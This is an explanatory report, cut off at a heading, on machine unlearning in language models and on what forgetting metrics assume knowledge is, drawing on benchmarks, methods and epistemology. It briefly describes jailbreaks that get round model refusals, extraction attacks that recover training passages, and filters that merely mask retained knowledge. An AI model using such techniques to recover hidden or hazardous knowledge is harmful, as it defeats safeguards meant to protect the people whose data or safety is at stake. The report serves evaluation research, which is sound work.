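# What forgetting metrics assume knowledge in a language model is

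## Unlearning and the four things a forgetting metric can take knowledge to be

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses some chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, which absorb private details, copyrighted books and hazardous technical knowledge from their training text. After attempting unlearning, researchers test the model and get a number, such as the probability of a sentence, a score on a quiz or the accuracy of a small classifier. Whether that number is evidence of forgetting depends on what it means for the model to know the material. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to know a fact, and the common tests also rest on different assumptions about what knowing is.

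### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability goes to "Paris" and the remainder spreads thinly over thousands of other tokens. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its T tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place:

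P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Long answers tend to have low probabilities because more token probabilities are multiplied together, so researchers often average per token by taking the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 has a probability of about 0.41 and a length-normalised probability of about 0.74.

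A decoding method turns the model's probabilities into text. Under greedy decoding, the program picks the most probable token at every step, so the same question always gets the same answer. Under sampling, it draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Lowering a setting called temperature concentrates the draw on the most probable tokens, and at zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

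The choice between greedy decoding and sampling matters a good deal for unlearning. Greedy decoding never produces a first token with a probability of 5% if another token is more likely, but 64 samples will include it at least once about 96% of the time. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, point out that unlearning benchmarks use greedy decoding almost exclusively, while deployed systems commonly sample. In one of their examples, a news article reports that a Polish bus route to Hel, number 666, will become 669. After unlearning with NPO, the model's greedy answer to a question about the new number was an irrelevant fragment about debris, but the most revealing of 64 samples began with "669". The most revealing samples from the original model and from a model never trained on the article also contained 669. The question mentioned 666, so 669 was not hard to guess, and a single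 correct answer among many samples is weak evidence that any knowledge survived unlearning.

### What unlearning aims at, and why people want it

The standard set-up has a developer who trains an original model on some body of data. Part of the data becomes the forget set, the material to remove, and what is left is the retain set, whose knowledge should survive. The obvious way to forget is to start again and train on the retain set alone. The result is a reference model, in which the knowledge is absent because it never went in. Unlearning is the attempt to get an unlearned model that resembles the reference model without paying for the retraining. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, write the task as a minimisation:

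p_u = argmin D(p, p*)

Here p* is the output distribution of the reference model, D is a measure of distance between distributions, and p is any distribution that the unlearning method can produce. Because D compares outputs, two models that respond identically to every input count as having forgotten equally, whatever their weights contain. Using D this way therefore assumes that a model's knowledge is determined by its outputs.

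In practice, there is usually no reference model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 180 papers, notes that retraining a large model for the comparison is generally too expensive, and that outside auditors cannot see proprietary training data. It adopts a different goal, that the unlearned model should no longer memorise content from the forget set and should preserve everything else. This goal doesn't require a second model for comparison, but it does require an account of what memorising is.

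Early unlearning research had a narrower aim. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, trace it to privacy regulation and to methods for exact unlearning, such as splitting the training data into shards and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion request requires retraining only one of them. The legal pressure came from Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to have personal data erased. Concerns about copyright came later, with lawsuits such as the one the New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft, as did the worry that a model might help someone build a weapon or attack a network.

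Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, divides these motives into access revocation, where someone takes back data that a developer had in effect borrowed, and model correction, where the developer wants to repair a model that learned something undesirable. Revocation may require proof that the data is gone, but he argues that weaker evidence can be enough for correction, since people already deploy models they judge safe enough. Ren and colleagues similarly distinguish compliance with data protection law, which may require real removal, from filtering out harmful knowledge, which may need only suppression of the output.

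Suppressing a model's output may not be enough when the knowledge is hazardous. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, and that attackers get round the refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts built for the purpose. It argues that an unlearned model should be safer because it has no dangerous knowledge to give, even after a successful jailbreak. Suppressing the output alone would not provide that protection.

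### The main families of method

Gradient ascent adjusts a model's weights to raise the loss, −log P(y | x), on the forget set, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss on the training text. It has no natural stopping point. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that an example's effect on the weights does not fade once the model has stopped predicting it, so the model drifts steadily from where it began and soon produces gibberish, a failure the paper calls catastrophic collapse.

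Their own method, NPO, borrows from preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of better and worse answers. NPO uses only the worse answers, which it takes from the forget set. If r is the ratio of a forget-set answer's current probability to its probability in the original model, the loss is the average of (2/β) log(1 + r^β), where the user sets β. Differentiating gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by a weight, 2r^β / (1 + r^β). The weight starts at 1, when r = 1. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundred times less probable, so the updates shrink as the text becomes improbable. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

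Both of those work on the probability of text. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), introduced by Li and colleagues, works on activations, the internal numbers a network computes while processing text. At one chosen layer, training pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a large vector in a fixed random direction and keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their values in the original model. This makes the hazardous input harder for later layers to use.

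Researchers disagree about which of these methods even try to remove knowledge. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as methods intended to remove it, and RMU as one that suppresses it. Li and colleagues present RMU as a way of removing hazardous knowledge, though they concede that, since it changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". To test this, they trained small classifiers to read the right answers off the unlearned models' activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance, so they concluded that RMU does more than hide the information. They also investigated whether RMU holds up under further training. In the first test, knowledge counts as present if a simple classifier can read it from the activations, and in the second, if more training can bring it back.

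### TOFU and WMDP

Much of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, for instance that Carmen Montenegro writes mostly historical fiction. Because these authors do not exist, a model can have learned about them only from this dataset. Researchers first fine-tune a model, which means giving it a short further round of training, on all 4,000 pairs. This raised a version of Llama 2 from 0.36 to 0.98 on a measure of word overlap with the true answers. They then try to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

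TOFU is convenient because producing a reference model takes little compute. One fine-tunes the same base model on the remaining authors only and compares the unlearned model with it. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the benchmark the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models, and *ICCU* (2026) still pairs it with WMDP. The same design is also a weakness, because the facts are few, recently added to the model, and confined to one dataset, whereas real knowledge of virology is scattered across pretraining.

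WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, deals with that harder kind. It consists of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which experts wrote at a cost of over $200,000. (The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, which announced the first release, gives 4,157.) The questions leave out the most dangerous information because publishing it would help attackers. They instead cover its precursors, neighbours and components, hence "proxy" in the name. This design does not establish whether the scores track harm.

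WMDP has no reference model and instead compares a model's score with chance, which is 25%. The model's answer to a question is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest logit. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions, while its score on a general knowledge test fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. They warn against drawing the converse conclusion from a high score, because the model may have the facts but be unable to reason with them. Their inference from low scores also assumes that a model that has the facts will pick the right letter.

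### Four conceptions of knowledge

A harmless invented fact makes the differences easier to see. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) introduces a synthetic dataset, EDU-RELAT, with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people. One of the facts is "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross". Two others are that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and that he is Wyatt's father. The dataset also contains 48 inference rules, one of which derives the first fact from the other two. (The rule overlooks stepchildren, but it holds in this family.) Suppose someone has tried to make a model forget who Camila's child is.

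On the string-probability conception, a model knows a fact if it assigns high probability to certain texts. An unlearned model might assign very low probability to the sentence "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross", and so lack the fact in this sense, yet still answer "child" when asked who Wyatt Ross is to Camila Flores.

On the answering conception, knowledge is a disposition to answer correctly when asked. A model can lose this disposition even though the correct answer is exactly as probable as before. For example, if "I don't know" has overtaken "Wyatt Ross" as the most probable reply, greedy decoding will never produce the name. Maini and colleagues call this an illusion of forgetting.

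Knowing a fact can also mean being able to use it in inference or reach it by inference, which is the reasoning conception. A model might name Wyatt when asked for Camila's child but be unable to work out that Camila's mother is his grandmother. Another might have no direct answer about Camila's child but infer it from the two facts about Xavier. However, a model that has learned the premises may still fail to draw the conclusion. *Behemoth* (2026) describes training models on made-up facts such as "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". Adding the third kind of fact cut the number of people a model could learn accurately by a third, to around 80,000. A model that inferred these facts from the other two kinds would have needed little extra room for them, so the drop suggests that it was largely storing them one by one.

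On the stored-content conception, a model knows a fact when its weights or activations hold that fact as information, whether or not the model ever expresses it. A model that declines every question about the Ross family may still have activations from which a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on those activations, can identify Wyatt as Camila's child. Conversely, a model whose weights hold only the two facts about Xavier does not store who Camila's child is, but it may still give the right name by combining those facts when asked.

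Each conception has its usual metrics and way of going wrong. A false pass occurs when the metric indicates forgetting but the model still has the knowledge in the sense that matters for the claim.

| Conception | Typical metric | What counts as forgotten | A typical false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| String-probability | Length-normalised probability of the known answer | The probability is as low as in the reference model | The trained wording becomes improbable, but a paraphrase does not |
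| Answering | Multiple-choice accuracy, or word overlap between the greedy answer and the truth | Accuracy at chance, or little overlap | The greedy answer is wrong or a refusal, but repeated sampling brings out the fact |
| Reasoning | Questions that depend on the fact, or a check for other facts that imply it | The model can neither use the fact nor reach it | The test closes one route to the fact and misses another |
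| Stored-content | Accuracy of a probe on activations | The probe does no better than chance | The information remains in a form that the probe cannot read |

The last column depends on the claim at stake. Suppose a newspaper wants a model to stop reproducing its articles. If unlearning makes the exact wording improbable but the model can still describe the events, that may be a good result for the newspaper. But if Camila Flores were a real person who asked a developer to erase information about her family ties under Article 17, and the developer showed her the same kind of score while the model still named her child, the score would be a false pass.

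## What philosophers and computer scientists say it takes to know a fact

Computer scientists who define knowledge in a language model tend to choose the answering conception. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, treat a model as having mastered a fact if it correctly answers the question about it. They delete the name from a sentence such as "The president of the United States in 2024 is Biden", give the model the rest, and check whether its output is in a set of acceptable answers ("Biden", "Joe Biden" and so on). This definition makes a correct answer sufficient for mastery but doesn't make it necessary, so it doesn't support the inference unlearning researchers need, from a wrong answer to missing knowledge.

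Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, has stricter definitions. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) rewrites five of them so that researchers can test a language model against each one.

### Five definitions and a platypus

Most of the five definitions build on belief. Fierro and colleagues count a model as believing a statement p if it has high confidence in p relative to the alternatives. The raw probability of the sentence isn't enough, because most models give fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. To believe that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child, a model must favour his name over other names. Some internal tests turn this comparison into a ranking.

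Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge is just true belief. He rules out lucky guesses with a strict definition of belief, under which a person must hold related beliefs too. For example, nobody can believe a mathematical conjecture without having related beliefs about numbers. Fierro and colleagues turn this into three conditions for a model to know a statement p. The model must believe p, believe everything that follows logically from p, and believe nothing that implies p is false. The second condition is impossible to check in full because infinitely many statements follow from any p, so they suggest testing a sample.

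The justification definition requires a reason for the belief instead of closure under implication. Mary knows that there are five oranges on the table if there are five, she believes there are five, and she believes it because she counted them. For a language model, the reason could be a training document that plainly states the fact, or a correct chain of reasoning that leads to it.

In 1963 Edmund Gettier objected that a justified true belief can still be right by luck. For example, John looks into a field, sees what he takes to be a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. The animal is a dog, but a real sheep is standing out of sight. Linda Zagzebski's virtue definition deals with such cases by requiring the believer to reach the truth because they aimed at it as an intellectually virtuous person would. In the version for language models, truthfulness alone must motivate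 the belief. Fierro and colleagues concede that how to test this is an open question, but they point to a partial check, in which researchers discard any fact that a model can predict without using critical parts of the question. A similar check would help with unlearning, where a good guess can look like knowledge that survived. For example, a model might guess that bus route 666 was renumbered 669.

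On J. L. Austin's more pragmatic view, knowing something means being able to make correct and relevant assertions about the subject. The version for models resembles Sartwell's definition, but it covers only relevant consequences, and the model only has to probably get them right, with 95% as a possible threshold.

Timothy Williamson thinks that nobody can analyse knowledge into simpler parts, and that belief should be explained through knowledge. Fierro and colleagues adapt this to language models by saying that a model knows a fact if the fact is in its "knowledge bank". The adaptation is loose, because Williamson's claim is about which concept explains the other, not about where facts are stored. It is also hard to test. If the bank is whatever the model outputs, then every assertion counts as knowledge. If the bank is a component of the network, Fierro and colleagues knew of nobody who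 had found one. They recommend using the other definitions.

To show that the choice of definition matters, they asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct about platypuses, using greedy decoding. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and, consistent with that, that they have fur. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model does not meet Sartwell's definition. When asked to explain step by step, however, it listed the features that make an animal a mammal, went through those that platypuses have, and explained that platypuses belong to an unusual group called monotremes. It therefore meets the justification definition. It also meets Austin's, because that definition allows an occasional wrong consequence and "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals.

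Both verdicts are open to doubt. "Mammals do not lay eggs" can be a rule with exceptions, like "birds fly", and the model's explanation described monotremes as mammals that lay eggs. If the sentence is such a rule, the model did not contradict itself. The justification is doubtful too. The philosopher Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that the reasoning a model writes down is often an inaccurate account of the process behind its answer. The step-by-step explanation shows that the model can justify the claim well, but the model may have answered "yes" for some other reason.

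For unlearning, these definitions have an awkward property. Every condition that makes knowledge harder to attribute makes forgetting easier to claim. Suppose a developer tries to remove the fact about Camila, and afterwards the model still names Wyatt as her child but answers "no" when asked whether she has any children. It now believes something that implies the fact is false, so by Sartwell's definition it no longer knows it. By the justification definition, a developer could succeed by leaving the name in place and destroying only the model's ability to explain it. Neither result would help a real Camila who wanted her family ties erased. A strict definition may be the right one for deciding whether to trust a model's answers, but a claim of forgetting should have to survive a lenient one. (Work on deep unlearning uses implication for a different purpose, to find the other facts that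 must go if the target is to stay forgotten.)

### What 105 researchers thought

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, of whom about half identified as philosophers and 36% as computer scientists. They read a story in which forensic and DNA analysis proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, and rated statements expressing the five definitions on a scale from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5, and "disagreed" means a rating of 1 or 2.

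| Definition of knowledge | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Primitive, not analysable | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive success | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Of the philosophers, 54% said that large language models do not have knowledge now, in practice, and 11% said that they do. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. The other 35% of each group gave neither answer; the form also let people say that they were undecided, that the question was too unclear, or that there was no fact of the matter. More people in both groups said that language models can know things in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). Only 22% of the philosophers denied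 that non-human entities can know, so their doubts were not mainly about machines or animals as such.

The survey is a weak guide to what either profession thinks. The researchers recruited volunteers through mailing lists and their own contacts, and the groups were small, with roughly 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists. Even with random samples, the 23-point gap between the two "no" answers would have a margin of error of about 20 points. The wording may also have affected the answers. The statement of Austin's view included "useful", which Fierro and colleagues suspect put some people off, and the statement of Sartwell's view left out the consistency requirement.

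Even a larger and better sample would show only how experts use the word "know", not whether a particular model has lost a particular fact. The two definitions that did best with both groups, justification and virtue, concern how a belief came about, while the usual unlearning metrics measure only whether the model still gives the right text or answer. How a belief came about matters little for forgetting, since people who want an answer removed want it removed whether or not the model had good grounds for it.

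### Dispositions and inner representations

A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers calls beliefs like this dispositional, because they are usually inactive but can become active, and contrasts them with occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given time. In a neural network, he locates dispositional attitudes in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations. A probe applied to activations can only read what a particular input has made active, so if it doesn't detect a fact, the weights may still hold it.

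Philosophers disagree about what a dispositional belief is. Dispositionalists hold that it is only a readiness to act and respond in certain ways. Mumford's *Dispositions* (1998) describes having a belief as being disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances. The classic source for the view is Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Eric Schwitzgebel, a contemporary defender, thinks of a belief as a profile of dispositions that a person can fit more or less closely. When someone fits the profile only in part, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether they believe the thing.

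Language models often show a partial fit. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited one part of a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A dispositionalist can describe this model completely by listing what it does and doesn't do, without deciding whether it "really" believes that the tower is in Rome. The same is true of an unlearned model that names Wyatt in answer to some questions but not others.

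Representationalists, of whom Jerry Fodor is the best known, think that a belief is an inner state with a content. A person who believes that it is raining has something in the head that represents rain and functions as a belief. Their behaviour is evidence of the belief but does not constitute it. This view fits naturally with the stored-content conception. Representationalists also need to explain what makes an inner state represent one thing and not another, and Chalmers sorts the usual accounts by whether they appeal to information or to use. On an information account, a pattern of activations represents Wyatt if it reliably occurs when Wyatt is the topic. On a use account, the pattern represents Wyatt if it drives later processing and behaviour that concern him. Few philosophers think either is sufficient alone, and many recent theories combine them.

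Beliefs that nobody has formulated are a problem for representationalism. As Chalmers notes, someone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, and no finite head or network can store infinitely many beliefs separately. A representationalist must either deny that these are beliefs or accept that believing something can consist in being ready to derive it from other beliefs. The same problem arises on a small scale when an unlearned model keeps the two facts about Camila's husband Xavier and works out the third on request.

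Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four tests for whether something inside a model counts as a representation of what it believes. They accept that on many accounts a belief needs no inner representation, but they look for one because behaviour is a poorer guide to a language model's beliefs than to a person's. An economist can get people to report their honest probabilities by paying them according to the accuracy of their forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, inspect and alter every number in the network.

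Accuracy, in their terms, means that the representation correctly marks statements as true or false on topics the model ought to know about. Coherence means that it gives consistent verdicts on logically related statements and on rewordings. Uniformity means that the same method of reading the representation works across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. Use means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output. They argue that accuracy alone is too easy to satisfy. An earlier probe had reached over 80% accuracy on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but when they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had evidently picked up something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

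These standards for belief are demanding, so they run into the same difficulty as the strict definitions of knowledge. If unlearning left the information about Wyatt in the activations but disconnected it from the model's output, the model would fail the use requirement and no longer count as believing it, even though someone might be able to reconnect the information. Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity partly because an irregular representation is hard for investigators to find and read, so a failure of uniformity may reflect the limits of the available instruments. Their tests are well suited to deciding when to trust a probe that indicates a belief, but much less suited to certifying that a fact is gone.

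### Whether unlearning removes a disposition or masks it

If knowing a fact is a disposition to answer correctly, we would expect to test for it by asking. That expectation rests on what philosophers call the simple conditional analysis, which Ryle and others endorsed. It holds that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if, and only if, it would respond that way in the right conditions. For example, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) reviews several kinds of counterexample to this analysis, and each has a counterpart in unlearning.

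A fragile glass packed in foam won't break when struck, but most people would say it is still fragile. The foam masks the disposition by blocking the process that leads from striking to breaking, without changing the glass. Mark Johnston introduced the term, and Alexander Bird made the same point with poison, which remains poisonous even when an antidote stops it from killing. *Teleological Dispositions* discusses the poison case. The unlearning counterpart is a filter that deletes the name "Wyatt Ross" from everything a model outputs. The filter leaves the weights unchanged, and the name returns when the filter is removed.

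Other counterexamples involve what C. B. Martin called finks. Martin imagined a device that cuts the power to a live electrical wire whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire is live, but it would not conduct if touched, because the test itself removes the disposition. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, gives the example of a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass and would cast a spell to make it unbreakable the moment anything struck it. Lewis concludes that the glass is still fragile, because it is an exact duplicate of other fragile glasses from the same production line. A company could build something similar by switching to a different model whenever a question about the Ross family arrives.

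Finks can also work in reverse. Martin's device can be set up to make a dead wire live on contact, so that the wire conducts only because it is being tested. Tests for surviving knowledge can fail in the same way. A prompt that mentions Xavier's marriage and his son gives the model what it needs to name Camila's child, so a right answer doesn't show that the model had retained the fact. Testing by further training carries a similar risk.

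Lewis's own analysis handles finks by looking for a cause inside the object. A glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property, such as its molecular structure, that would combine with a blow to break it, provided the glass kept that property long enough. The sorcerer's glass has that structure until the spell removes it, so it counts as fragile. The analysis doesn't help with the glass packed in foam, which keeps its structure throughout and still doesn't break. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis replies by specifying the conditions more precisely. The packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, and we don't also have to say that it is disposed to break when struck in its packing.

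Unlearning is harder to classify than a filter because it changes the weights, so whatever blocks the answer is part of the model itself. Philosophers have argued about a very similar case. Sungho Choi imagines an object with the same microstructure as a fragile glass, plus a further intrinsic property that would destroy that microstructure as soon as anything struck the object. Choi says that the object isn't fragile, because protection from inside removes a disposition, while protection from outside only hides it. Several others, including Randolph Clarke and Michael Fara, have criticised this view. If an unlearning method left most of the network as it was but retrained a few layers to scramble any input about the Ross family, Choi's reasoning would suggest that the model had lost the disposition to name Wyatt. His critics could say that the model still had the disposition and that the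 retrained layers only hid it.

The disagreement matters less once the conditions are stated. People who can only send questions to a company's server cannot remove the retrained layers, so for them the scrambling is permanent. People who have the weights may be able to undo it, much as someone might unpack a glass. The same network can therefore be disposed to produce the name in some circumstances and not in others, and a developer who reports only that "the knowledge is gone" has left out the circumstances that determine whether the claim is true.

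Even with access fixed, the result depends on which questions count. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. Suppose there are 100 ways to ask who Camila's child is, of which 80 are plain questions and 20 are unusual, such as role-play, unfinished sentences or questions in other languages. The original model names Wyatt in 95 of the 100. The unlearned model names Wyatt in none of the plain cases and 15 of the unusual ones, so the same model has a rate of 0% on plain questions, 75% on unusual ones and 15% overall. Critics of Manley and Wasserman object that there is no obvious way to weigh one case against another, and anyone who builds an unlearning benchmark has the same problem.

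For ordinary users, it makes sense to weight each way of asking by how often people use it. An average is the wrong measure for a determined attacker, who will search for a prompt that works and then use only that one, so a single success may be enough. But not every possible prompt should count, because one of them contains the answer. The 20 unusual prompts are giving the name away if the reference model also names Wyatt in response to most of them. If it never does, the unlearned model's 15 successes are good evidence that something remains from training.

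When a model's answers are sampled, it might give Wyatt's name with a probability of 5%. It then has some tendency to give the name, but it is not true that it *would* give it if asked once. Alan Hájek's *Minkish dispositions* describes dispositions that a thing might not display even when prompted, and treats such cases as a refutation of the simple analysis.

### Knowing how to do something

Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is the case. Someone can recite the rules of chess and good advice about strategy and still play badly, while a good player may be unable to state the principles behind their moves. He also argued that intelligent action can't always require consulting a rule first. Consulting a rule is something people can do well or badly, so it would require another rule, and so on without end. At some point a person must simply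 be able to apply what they know. Intellectualists reply that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact, namely that a certain way of doing it works.

The four conceptions in this report do not divide neatly into knowing that and knowing how. A model that has the two facts about Xavier but fails to combine them might gain nothing from also learning the sentence "a husband's child is his wife's child", because it lacks the ability to put sentences together. The reasoning conception therefore involves some knowing how, even when the target is a single fact.

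Definitions like those that Fierro and colleagues collected cover knowing that something is true, but set aside knowing how to do something. Tests made of factual questions also leave out know-how. After unlearning, a model might fail questions about the parts of a procedure and still be able to guide someone through it, if it can recognise mistakes and suggest what to try next. It might also retain every fact but be unable to help when something goes wrong. This distinction is especially important in hazardous laboratory work, where much of the difficulty may lie in tacit skill.

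### Whether a metric needs a theory of knowledge

Someone who builds benchmarks might reply that measuring forgetting doesn't require a theory of knowledge, just as thermometers were useful before anyone had a good theory of heat. On this deflationary reply, a developer should say what the unlearned model is for, choose a test that fits that purpose, and report the score, leaving philosophers to decide whether the model "knows" anything.

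Recent work on capabilities shows what that might look like. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as a measurable behaviour. The definition requires a distribution Q of queries, a distribution P of prompts to put them in, and a metric m. The capability is present in a model M if

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ,

where the average runs over queries q from Q and prompts p from P. The average must also stay significantly above the baseline τ and survive small changes of wording. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly treats a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test conditions. It warns against reading much into one failed item, since the cause may be an ambiguous question or a fault in how the program extracts the answer. Neither definition mentions belief, justification or minds.

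Chalmers also gives the reply some philosophical support. He thinks disputes about which states are *really* beliefs are at least partly verbal, and he suggests that researchers can avoid them by stipulating a broader notion that doesn't require a mind. Even a thermostat has goals and represents the temperature in this broader sense. The platypus example gives no reason to reject the reply either, because the definitions agree about every answer the model gave, even though they disagree about what to call its state.

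It works well for some claims about unlearning. A newspaper that only wants its articles kept out of a chatbot's answers can agree with the developer on a sample of prompts and a maximum overlap with the original text, without either having to decide what the model knows. The conditions have to be explicit because they determine the result. Suppose the baseline is 5% for the 100 ways of asking about Camila's child. The unlearned model has the capability to name Wyatt if P covers all 100 equally, but not if P covers only the 80 plain questions.

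Problems arise when a claim goes beyond the conditions of the test. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through training. A developer who says that unlearning has *removed* a capability presumably means that it is absent. But a low average over one set of prompts would appear whether the capability was latent or absent. To tell the two apart, a tester has to try other prompts and interventions, and choosing them requires some idea of what might still be in the model.

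Suppose two models both score 0% on the plain questions about Camila. One is the original model behind a filter, and the other is a reference model that never encountered the Ross family. If the models will only be used on a website where people ask plain questions, it's reasonable to treat them as equivalent. But if the company publishes the weights, anyone can run the original model without its filter and get the name, which the reference model never learned. A defender of the deflationary reply would correctly say that the new use requires a different test. However, the company can't use the old scores to choose that test or to predict that the two models will behave differently. It can predict this from a belief about why each model failed to give the name.

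Chalmers makes a related point against explaining AI systems without attributing anything like beliefs or goals to them. He says one could in principle predict every output from the algorithm, but the explanation might miss generalisations. For example, "The model gave no correct answer to these 80 questions" describes only those questions. "The model has no information about this family" also predicts the results of another 80 questions, a translated question or a probe, any of which could show it to be false. A developer doesn't need a definition of knowledge that would satisfy philosophers, but any claim about untested conditions needs a hypothesis about what the model retains. The four conceptions are useful as a source of such hypotheses and of experiments that could refute them.

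## Measuring how probable the model finds a text

The string-probability conception has the simplest metric of the four. Anyone who can see a model's token probabilities can run the known answer through the model once and multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens, without sampling or grading any output.

The length-normalised form, which is the T-th root of that product for an answer of T tokens, can hide a low probability on the token that matters. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, of which 19 are predictable wording with probabilities close to 1 and one is a name whose probability unlearning has reduced to 0.01. The whole answer then has a probability of about 0.01, but its length-normalised probability is 0.79. The probability of the whole answer can mislead in the opposite direction. If the 19 ordinary tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and the name has 0.95, the whole answer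 has a probability of about two in a million, although the model would almost always produce the name after the preceding tokens.

### Forgetting as protection against extraction

In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2023) unlearned specific token sequences from a language model, which they believed no one had done before. They wanted developers to be able to honour deletion requests without retraining. They had in mind an extraction attack, in which someone gives the model the beginning of a training passage and gets the rest back. They used gradient ascent to unlearn 200-token passages that are fairly easy to extract from GPT-Neo, a family of open models. They called the method "knowledge unlearning" because they took the knowledge in question to be "represented by sequences of tokens", which is the string-probability conception.

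They used two measures. Memorization accuracy (MA) is the share of positions in a passage x of T tokens at which the model's most probable next token is the true one:

MA(x) = (number of positions t where argmax P(· | x_{<t}) = x_t) / (T − 1)

Extraction likelihood (EL) comes closer to an actual attack. The tester cuts the passage at position t, lets the model continue greedily, and works out what share of the n-token runs in the continuation also occur in the true remainder. EL is the average over cut points:

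EL_n(x) = [1 / (T − n)] × Σ OVERLAP_n(continuation from x_{<t}, true remainder x_{≥t}), for t = 1 to T − n

Jang and colleagues set n to 10, so only ten matching tokens in a row count as a success. MA is usually much higher than EL because the tester restores the true text after every mistake when computing MA, but lets the model's mistakes accumulate when computing EL.

A passage counted as forgotten once its EL and MA scores both fell to the average for 10,000 passages the model had not seen in training. For the largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, the thresholds were 5.5% for EL and 34.0% for MA. The model predicts a third of the tokens in unfamiliar text correctly because much of ordinary prose is predictable. Unlearning 32 passages at once lowered EL from 70.4% to 1.6% and MA from 93.4% to 31.0%, while average accuracy on nine general benchmarks went from 52.3% to 51.9%. The smallest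 model's performance declined more, with its score on dialogue tasks dropping from 9.4 to 2.6.

The thresholds take the place of a reference model, but they come from other texts and, by the paper's own account, depend on which texts are chosen. A model would find a standard software licence easy to predict even if it had never encountered that copy, but not a random account number, so one threshold can't be right for both. Averaging over 200 tokens is also a problem because a model could predict every digit of a phone number, which takes up only a few tokens, while the passage as a whole passed.

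Even so, probability is the right kind of measure when the harm comes from the exact string. An account number has essentially one wording, since changing a digit makes it a different number. Jang and colleagues cite Iruda, a South Korean chatbot that produced people's exact home addresses and bank account numbers and became the subject of a lawsuit in 2021. Probability also suits the case of a newspaper that objects only to word-for-word copying, but it covers only part of a complaint that extends to close imitations.

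### One fact, many wordings

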